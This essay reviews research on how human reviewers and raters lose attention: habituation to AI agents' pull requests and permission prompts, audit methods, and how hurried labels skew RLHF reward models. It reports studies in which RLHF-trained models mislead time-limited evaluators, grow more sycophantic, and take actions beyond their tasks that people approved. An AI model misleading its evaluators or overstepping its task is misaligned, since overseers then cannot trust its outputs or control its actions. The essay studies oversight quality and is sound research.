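Ordinary fatigue should not build up over months, because people recover when they sleep. A gradual change in reviewers' judgments over that time needs another explanation, and *Habituation at the Gate* is the most detailed attempt to find one for AI outputs. It covers pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public projects over about seven months in 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of them, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

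Some people reviewed far more than others, so the researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided the sequence into tenths.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

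Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply seeing easier work. Approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done and hardly depended on the date. Reviewers also had not become more lenient in general. Their approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. For pull requests that humans wrote for the same projects, the rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, although that last figure rests on only 207 reviews.

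The researchers give three remaining explanations: reviewers may have learned that agents deserve more trust, approved changes without much scrutiny because of a growing backlog, or become habituated. The backlog explanation has some support, since the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

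The researchers favour habituation over increased trust as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable commented about as much as before. If reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, the researchers argue, they would have approved more often but inspected the code as closely as before.

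This argument is weaker than it seems, because the number of comments depends on the faults a reviewer finds as well as the effort they make. If the code gets better, an equally careful reviewer will find less to criticise, comment less and approve more, which would produce the same correlation.

Justified trust can also reduce effort. Suppose a full check takes five minutes and always finds the fault, and a missed fault takes two hours to repair. Checking then saves time only if more than about 4% of changes are faulty. A reviewer who correctly learns that the agent's error rate has dropped from 10% to 2% should stop fully checking every change, at least where no fault could do lasting harm.

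The agents may well have improved. The four main ones all received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The finding that experience mattered more than the date counts against this explanation, but not decisively. Reviewers gain experience as the months pass, and half of them had done no more than 17 reviews, so the analysis had little data to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Reviewers who also assign the agents' tasks may have learned to pick suitable ones, in which case the code would improve with the reviewer's experience.

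The comparison with human code doesn't distinguish trust from habituation either, because both would make people more lenient towards agents in particular. Habituation usually follows a long series of cases without problems, but these reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests even at the end.

Habituation remains plausible, and more than one explanation may be true. But higher approval is not direct evidence that reviewers considered fewer alternatives, because nobody recorded what they thought of while reading. If their thinking had narrowed, they might no longer think of the empty list. A reviewer could also approve more without any narrowing, either because they think of the empty list but don't bother to test it, or because they test it and find that the agent now handles it correctly.

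### Runs of identical labels

Data labelling can produce more detailed records, because labelling software often logs the time of every decision. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, used such records to study three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The labels were positive, negative and neutral, plus two for rare cases. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches over about two months. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last.

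The students also gave the same label in longer runs, which grew from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the students were labelling automatically.

Run length is an ambiguous sign, though, because it also depends on the mix of labels. If labels come in random order and label $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total, the average run length is about

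$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}.$$

With the mix in the finished dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), this gives 1.6. If 5% of a batch were positive and the rest split evenly between negative and neutral, it would give 1.8. A batch with few positive tweets could therefore have longer runs even if the students were fully attentive.

The students' speed did not indicate the quality of their labels. The typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came before agreement collapsed. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

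Agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when more than a day passed between the first label and the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time are in a similar state and apply similar standards. They also point out that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, which led the students to spread the work over more days.

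This makes it hard to isolate the effect of timing, because the tweets the students labelled together came mostly from the early batches, when they were also fresher. Near-perfect agreement on a subjective task might even mean they sat together and talked. Agreement did decline, but fatigue, habituation, competing coursework and separate schedules could all have contributed.

### Approving an agent's requests

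Users of coding agents make far more decisions, though smaller ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' requests for permission. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

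That account describes habituation, but others describe different causes. One interviewee, under time pressure with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said he would not read anything. Some had relaxed because the agent had proved reliable or ran in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, and their trust may be justified. All of these people would leave the same record of approvals, so Salerno and colleagues warn against permission systems that treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

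They also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. That rate could be careless or correct, depending on how many of the requests were harmful. Another experiment they describe is more telling. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and in most cases where the agent overstepped its task, a person had explicitly approved the action.

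People become more careless about some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. If the figures are roughly right, harmful requests that look routine pose the greatest danger.

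### Breaks, rotation and audits

If reviewers are tired, breaks should help. Ling and colleagues' results support sessions of about two hours for scoring speech, though a reviewer of difficult code might need shorter ones. Legal minimums are a poor guide because UK rules guarantee only a 20-minute break in a working day of more than six hours, according to *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*.

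Breaks will help less with habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too large a share of the agents' work. Moving reviewers from one agent to another may not be enough, because among those who had worked with several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of the three agents with the most data. Giving reviewers different work for a while might help more, but their replacements may know the code less well and miss faults that the regular reviewers would catch.

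Another option is to change what reviewers see. An agent that asks permission only for consequential actions gives people fewer chances to get used to clicking "allow". Managers seed errors mainly to measure attention, but doing so also makes faults less rare.

When standards drift, people may need retraining more than rest. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 teachers scored speech before and after training. Training brought their scores closer to each other's and to the reference scores, while further practice seemed to add little. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that labellers redo a few training items before each new batch, so that managers notice drift early.

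If reviewers trust the agent for good reason, breaks and rotation will help little, and an organisation might sensibly review fewer changes. But an update can make the agent worse, and a reviewer who approves changes without reading them won't notice. Their approval record will look as good as before.

Audits are therefore useful whichever explanation is right. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests a second look whenever one reviewer approves many changes in a row, but such streaks are common even among careful people. A reviewer who approves 93% of requests, each independently of the last, has a 23% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. Closely checking a random sample of approved work is more informative because it gives an estimate of how many faults get through. The study also recommends showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside the defects later found in the code, which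 would help them see whether their growing trust is justified.

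## How to find out how much attention raters are giving

Closely checking a sample of approved work shows roughly how many faults get through, but not why. The raters may have been short of time, distracted or tired, or they may never have thought to look for those faults. To find out, an organisation has to record the conditions they work under and measure how they reach their judgments.

### Record the conditions

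*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes an ID for each rater, but usually leave out workload, breaks and time on task. Timestamps can partly make up for this because they show how long a session lasted and when the rater paused, but a ten-minute pause could be a rest or work on another job.

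It is hard to reconstruct these conditions later, so labelling software should store them with each label:

- the time allowed, and whether the company pays for time beyond it
- the pay for the task
- any quota or speed target
- the time since the rater's last break and since the start of the shift
- any other work the rater had open

Much of the public information about these conditions comes from raters themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union for Alphabet's workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. It found that 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor, who checks facts all day on Google projects with five minutes per task, described herself as "a factory worker for knowledge". Another worker had five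 paid minutes to check videos that could last three hours, and could take longer only without pay.

The union and the advocacy group recruited people through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented, but other reports describe similar limits. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. Such limits can affect many labels at once. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors, employed about 1,400 raters on Google's work.

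Time limits also affect which tasks people do. More than 60% of the surveyed workers with time estimates had skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Labels on long outputs may therefore come mostly from people who were willing to rush. An audit of finished labels alone won't show this, so the software should record skipped tasks too.

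### Response time

Response time is easy to collect and most informative when it is very short. A rater who chooses between two 140-word answers in five seconds has not read them. Longer times are harder to interpret because people take longer when they are careful, when the task is difficult, and when they are distracted.

In one experiment, people who caught hidden mistakes had spent much longer on the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a planted mistake that the automatic checks missed. In the last two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had warned the programmers that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Programmers spent an average of 10.8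 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

Some of the difference may be a result of finding the defect, since repairing it and testing the repair take time. The difference therefore doesn't show that an extra five minutes would have helped the others.

Time limits make response times even less informative, because the times then partly reflect the timer. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes rating work in which the software measured his performance by his speed and gave a task to someone else if he ran over. A normal response time also doesn't prove that a person made the judgment. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the work.

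### Reading traces

A record of what raters read, and in what order, gives more detail. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected such records from 300 people, who each compared ten pairs of chatbot answers. The text was blurred except where the reader placed the mouse, so the mouse's path showed roughly what they were reading. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

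People re-read part of the text in 54% of trials. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, the one they rejected in 25%, and the prompt in 26%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were confirming their choice. If so, some re-reading adds little to the comparison set, because the rater is seeking reassurance about one answer and no longer looking for faults in either.

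Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while slow reading and going back and forth between the two answers were more common among those who disagreed. Those who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word, about 7% longer than the 315 for those who agreed. The most likely explanation is that some pairs of answers were closer than others. A close pair makes people hesitate and also divides their opinions. The re-reading may have been just a quick second look at an easy pair. A manager who rewarded fast reading because it was associated with agreement might therefore be rewarding people for getting easy pairs.

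The traces are more useful for showing what a rater cannot have considered than what they did consider. People skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. If a rater never uncovered the last sentence, they cannot have taken a fault in it into account. But a rater can read every line of the gift-card program without considering the case of an empty list.

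Uncovering text with a mouse also slows people down and may change how they read. Eye tracking avoids this problem, but it did not reliably identify careful checking in *Looks Fine to Me*. Across all programmers, those who fixed a silent defect moved their gaze less often. But the 16 who fixed one defect and missed another looked at more places per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish success from failure either.

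Mouse movements are especially misleading when pay depends on them. The monitoring software on Salomons's laptop counted movement as work, and a score below 65% could restrict his access to tasks. He started moving the mouse around as he read, and he avoided tasks that involved reading or watching video. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the silent defect and 43% when they didn't. Software that penalises stillness could therefore give the most careful work the lowest scores.

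### Repeated items and agreement

Another test is to give raters the same pair twice, some time apart, and see whether they make the same choice. Swapping the positions of the answers the second time also identifies raters who always click on the left. Long runs of identical labels are weaker evidence of this habit.

Suppose a rater pays attention to a share $a$ of items, always makes the same choice when attentive, and otherwise guesses. The two choices will match with probability

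$$a^2 + \frac{1-a^2}{2} = \frac{1+a^2}{2}.$$

If 80% of the repeated choices match, $a$ is about 0.77, so the rater was guessing on nearly a quarter of the items. The true share of guesses could be lower, because some pairs are so close that an attentive person might choose differently on another day. It could be higher if the rater remembered the first choice.

Consistency says little about how many alternatives a rater considers. Someone who never thinks of empty lists will approve the gift-card program both times.

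Agreement between raters has the same weakness. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The mouse-tracking study had an alpha of 0.25. If raters chose the left and right answers equally often, this means that two raters agreed on about 62% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, since the question was which answer was more helpful.

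High agreement can also mean that everyone is missing the same thing. Suppose each rater independently has a probability $q$ of noticing a program's only fault. Two raters will agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If hurried raters notice the fault 10% of the time, they agree 82% of the time. If more time raises the chance of noticing it to 50%, agreement falls to 50%, even though five times as many raters now give the right verdict. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that when raters share stressful conditions, checks based on agreement won't remove a bias they have in common. They present this as a hypothesis to test, since there is little direct evidence from people who label preferences.

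### What raters report

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding, rushed and frustrating a task was. It can identify tasks that people find exhausting, but it is less useful for finding missed faults, because a rater who overlooks a difficult problem may find the task easy.

Confidence is misleading for the same reason. Dissanayake and colleagues asked programmers after each task how sure they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where the silent defect remained, they answered 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence hardly changed in the second half of the experiment, even though by then they had seen the results of their first three tasks.

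Asking programmers how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more informative. They rated their thoroughness 4.1 on average when they fixed the silent defect and 3.5 when they didn't. The 16 programmers who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But some people give higher ratings than others, so a manager should compare a rater's answers with that person's usual ones. Even then, people may feel they were thorough because they found a defect.

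Raters also need to feel safe giving honest answers. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Raters who don't know what could get them fired have little reason to admit to skimming.

### Seeded errors

Managers can seed work with known errors and count how many go unnoticed. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* served this purpose, and programmers fixed 28 of 71 (39%), with 10 of 36 fixed in the first half of the experiment and 18 of 35 in the second. They readily noticed the visible failures, as one would expect, since a failed check came with a comment explaining the problem.

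The researchers also recorded what programmers did before submitting the code with silent defects:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Programmers fixed two more defects without going through all these steps.)

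Almost everyone did some checking, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. Many of the failures therefore look like people not testing a case that would expose the defect, though in five cases people had the revealing evidence and misread it.

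A catch rate depends heavily on which errors an auditor plants. Programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another task. An auditor who plants only obvious mistakes will get a misleadingly high catch rate, so the planted errors should resemble those that raters have missed before.

Planting errors can also change how people behave. One programmer said that failing a task in the first half made him suspect a trap, so he checked more carefully afterwards. This may partly explain why the catch rate nearly doubled. A visible failure might have a similar but shorter effect. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even so, auditors should wait until the end of the audit to tell raters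 which errors they missed.

### Ask what raters considered

None of these measures directly records the comparison set, since a rater who misses a seeded error may have thought of the fault without testing for it. The tests that programmers run are more direct evidence, because each one records an alternative they thought worth trying, but someone choosing between two chatbot answers may not run any tests.

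The auditor has to ask raters a question such as "Before you decided, what possible faults in this program did you consider?" The auditor can then compare their answers with a list of faults that an expert made without time pressure.

Some companies already collect part of this information. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies. The summary records how the rater interpreted the request. Asking raters whether the prompt could mean anything else would show whether they had considered other interpretations.

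Asking raters which faults they considered is meant to measure their attention, but it can also make them consider more faults. A rater who has to list possible faults before deciding will start looking for them, and may think to check how code handles an empty list only because of the question. Asking after the verdict avoids this for the first item, but raters may then claim to have considered faults they didn't, to appear careful. After a few such questions, they will also expect the next one and start preparing a list as they read.

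Auditors can limit these effects by locking the verdict before the question appears and asking about only a few randomly chosen items. They should also pay raters for the time spent answering, or the question will add to the time pressure. To see whether the questions change raters' judgments, auditors can randomly assign some raters to receive no questions and compare the two groups' catch rates.

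### An audit of 200 labels

Suppose a company audits 200 labels from raters who approve or reject model-written programs. It has planted errors in 20 of the programs and spread them evenly over the shift. The raters catch 12 of the 20, a catch rate of 60%.

Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

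With a catch rate $\hat p$ of 0.6, $n = 20$ errors and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the raters may be missing most errors of this kind or fewer than a quarter of them. The formula also assumes that each error is caught independently and with the same probability. If one careless rater was responsible for most of the misses, the average will be too high for that rater and too low for the others.

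This uncertainty carries over to the other 180 programs. Suppose the raters rejected 18 of them, and a careful second check finds that 12 of those were faulty. If raters catch 60% of faults, there were about 20 faulty programs, and about 8 got through. At a catch rate of 78%, about 3 got through, and at 39%, about 19 did. These estimates assume that real faults are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

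The company may want to know whether raters got worse during the shift. If they caught 8 of the 10 seeded errors in the first half and 4 of the 10 in the second, that would be weak evidence of a decline, because a difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 17% of the time. To estimate even the overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, the company would need more than 90 seeded errors. If it kept them at one in ten, it would have to audit more than 900 labels.

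The same score, 12 out of 20, would be much worse if the raters were choosing between two answers, one of which contained a planted error. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If raters choose correctly whenever they notice the error and guess otherwise, noticing a share $d$ of errors gives a score of $d + (1-d)/2$, so a score of 60% means they noticed only 20%.

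Finally, suppose that after raters gave their verdicts, the company asked them which kinds of fault they had considered. It asked about both the seeded programs and 20 ordinary ones, so that the question didn't reveal which programs contained seeded errors. For two of the eight missed errors, the rater had listed the right kind of fault but had not tested for it or had misread the result. For the other six, the rater had not listed it. More time for testing might help with the first two. For the other six, the rater needed to think of the fault first, and only an experiment that assigns load at random could show whether working conditions had prevented that.

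## How rater load enters preference data and reward models

An audit of this kind shows how often raters miss faults. The effect of their labels on a model depends on whether raters who miss a fault guess or tend to choose the same wrong answer.

### From a rater's state to a score

The formula that links labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so researchers often write it as

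$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers, and $r$ is the score. Training works backwards from choices to scores. If raters choose $y$ 70% of the time, the fitted gap between the scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If they choose it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41, and at 50% it is zero. Anything that changes how often raters choose an answer therefore changes its score, even if the answer is no better or worse.

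Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add the rater's state $s$ to the formula:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is a form of hidden context. The reward model doesn't take $s$ as an input, so it fits a single gap to the average of $p_s$ over the states in the dataset.

Their hypothesis is that raters strained by distressing material might come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately. This has not yet been tested on people who label preferences. The equation is more general, and $s$ could also represent time pressure, such as having ninety seconds left.

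Experiments have shown that labels can change while the goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives in a simple game, where a vehicle lost a point for every move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People could judge a drive by the points it earned or by how far it fell short of the best possible driving. Training people to use one of these rules moved their labels towards it, and rewording the question did the same in some cases.

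To judge a drive against the best possible one, a rater has to think of moves the vehicle didn't make. A distracted rater might just add up the points instead, although the researchers did not test this. They found that people failed to apply one of the rules in a new game after training, and they suspect the procedure was too tiring.

### Guessing and leaning the same way

Suppose raters compare a sound answer with a fluent one that contains a hidden flaw. Unhurried raters prefer the sound answer 70% of the time. Hurried raters might guess, choosing the sound answer 50% of the time, or they might be misled by the fluent answer and choose the sound one only 40% of the time. The table gives the share of all labels that favour the sound answer.

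| Labels from hurried raters | If hurried raters guess | If hurried raters lean towards the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 60% | 55% |
| Two thirds | 57% | 50% |
| Four fifths | 54% | 46% |
| All | 50% | 40% |

As long as some raters are unhurried, guessing by the others never reverses the order of the answers, but it makes that order harder to detect. With 15 labels from unhurried raters, the majority favours the sound answer about 95% of the time. If half the raters guess, a company could reach the same certainty by paying for about 65 labels.

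If hurried raters tend to prefer the flawed answer, it becomes more likely to win a majority once they supply more than two thirds of the labels, and collecting more labels makes this error more likely. When they supply four fifths of the labels, the sound answer wins a majority about 21% of the time with 101 labels and less than 1% of the time with 1,001.

A company can't tell from the labels alone which kind of error it has. A rate of 55% could mean that half the raters were hurried and leaned towards the flawed answer, or that three quarters were hurried and guessed. To find out, someone has to compare hurried and unhurried labels on the same pairs.

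Guessing can also bias preference data when answers differ in more than one way. Suppose hurried raters can't tell a sound answer from a flawed one, and all raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one 60% of the time when the two are equally sound. If the choice is between a sound but blunt answer and a flawed but warm one, unhurried raters weigh both differences and choose the sound answer about 61% of the time. Hurried raters notice only the tone and choose it 40% of the time. With equal numbers of hurried and unhurried raters, each answer is chosen about half the time. A fault that raters overlook at random therefore loses weight relative to everything they still notice, such as tone, length and formatting.

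Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a speed target may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the cost with a standard formula from survey research. If groups of $n$ raters have labels that correlate at $\rho$, the number of raters is effectively smaller by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation leaves the average choice rate unchanged but makes it much less certain than it would be with the same number of independent labels. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so 0.1 is only an example.

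### What damaged labels do to a reward model

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of bad labels directly by reversing a random share of the labels in a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, then training two small reward models on the altered data. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. Because a random guess matches the original label half the time, this is equivalent to raters guessing on about a third of the labels for the first model and two thirds for the second.

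Developers often check a reward model by measuring how frequently it prefers the answer that raters chose. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so the check hardly revealed the damage. It can also miss a bias that raters share. If the same hurried raters provide both the training and test labels, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well.

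The damaged models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with correct labels and 0.39 with half the labels reversed. Reversing half the labels removes all information about what people preferred, yet the scores were not random, so even raters who only guess may push a reward model towards superficial features.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the two answers were closest in score, the signal was nearly destroyed, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Hurried raters seem most likely to err on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater who can't decide would get about half of them right, so real haste should do less harm.

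Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for systematic error in real human labels. They found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistent raters err in a particular direction, so their errors don't simply cancel out.

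This is evidence against treating careless labels as harmless noise, but it doesn't show that load caused them. Inconsistent raters may have been hurried, or they may have had no settled opinion. Random guessing also pulls the average on a bounded scale towards the middle, which could explain some of the 13-point shift.

### How training enlarges a small shift

The last step is to train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original system. In the ideal case, the trained system produces each answer with probability

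$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original system and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If an error in the labels changes the score gap between two answers by $\Delta r$, it multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$.

If time pressure moves a choice rate from 50% to 53%, the score gap grows by 0.12. This small increase raises the odds of the favoured answer by 13% when $\lambda = 1$, but more than triples them when $\lambda = 0.1$.

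In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user believes. They showed mathematically that whether training makes agreement more or less common depends, to a first approximation, on whether answers that agree with the user score higher or lower on average than those that don't. By the same reasoning, training would make fluent but flawed answers more common if hurried raters had given them a higher average score.

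The bias can then persist after the raters stop labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that companies increasingly use AI models to judge answers, and a model that has learned a bias can pass it on through its own labels.

### Three minutes for a long passage

The study by Wen and colleagues is the best-known attempt to show that training on human approval can produce a system that fools people under a time limit. Ten students judged programs, and 35 other people judged answers to questions about long texts. The second group saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

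A passage of that length has roughly 3,750 words and would take about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words per minute. In three minutes, someone could read less than a fifth of it, even if they skipped the argument. They could search for the relevant paragraph but not check whether the rest of the passage contradicted it. For comparison, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found that people took an average of seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a difficult query.

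The programmers had longer, ten minutes per program, but in that time they had to understand the problem, read the code and write their tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The table gives the evaluators' error rates and how often they approved wrong outputs, before and after training.

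| Task and source of reward | Errors before | Errors after | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators worked as hard as before. Those answering questions used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

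People who use all the time available might well do better with more, but Wen and colleagues did not vary either limit, so we cannot tell from their study how much of the error came from haste.

A second gap matters more for understanding how raters affect the model. None of the three rewards came from the people working under the limits. One came from people whom earlier researchers had told to do their best without a time limit, another from users of a public chatbot website, and the third from an automatic rule. The website's users may have been hurried, since Wen and colleagues say that such feedback often comes from people who spend about a minute on it. Even so, the study measured how well a trained model fooled hurried people and did not test how training by hurried people changes a model.

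In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also question the training itself. They examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

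Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using complete passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

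They did not repeat the human evaluations, retrain the programming model or test the other reward model for questions. The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem because its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The evaluators did approve more wrong outputs after training, but this is now weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback would have the same effect.

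Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also have limited information. This is partly right. A reward model that never sees the passage resembles a rater with no time to open it, and the gap between 72% and chance roughly indicates how much could be lost in that extreme case. But real raters can read some of the passage in three minutes. The cuts also removed text from the answering model's input, so the loss did not come only from a poorly informed judge.

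Newer work is consistent with the original study but does not test load. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language became more common. Because it compared a model before and after training, it also cannot show whether less hurried raters would have rewarded better answers.

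### Recording conditions and weighting labels

A company that stores the time limit and workload with each label can use them as inputs to the reward model. The model can then learn how hurry changes raters' choices, and developers can use it to predict the scores that unhurried raters would give. This works only if hurried and unhurried raters have judged similar outputs. If every label on long programs came from hurried raters, the model's predictions of what unhurried raters would prefer in those programs would be guesses.

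A simpler option is to give hurried labels less weight. Suppose raters compare a sound answer with a flawed one and produce 1,000 labels. Of these, 800 come from hurried raters, who choose the sound answer 40% of the time, and 200 come from unhurried raters, who choose it 70% of the time. Counted equally, the labels favour the flawed answer by 540 to 460. The sound answer comes out ahead if each hurried label counts for less than half an unhurried one. Dropping the hurried labels leaves the 200 unhurried ones, which also favour the sound answer.

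Keeping hurried labels is sometimes better than dropping them. If the hurried raters had chosen the sound answer 60% of the time, all 1,000 labels together would show the correct ranking more reliably than the 200 unhurried ones alone. The right weight for hurried labels depends on how often they are correct, which a company has to measure. Dropping them can also leave some types of task underrepresented. If people rush mainly on long outputs, the remaining dataset will contain few long outputs.

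Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or giving less weight to labels that show no stable preference, which companies can identify by repeating questions. That should reduce guessing, but a rater who reliably prefers the fluent answer will pass the test.

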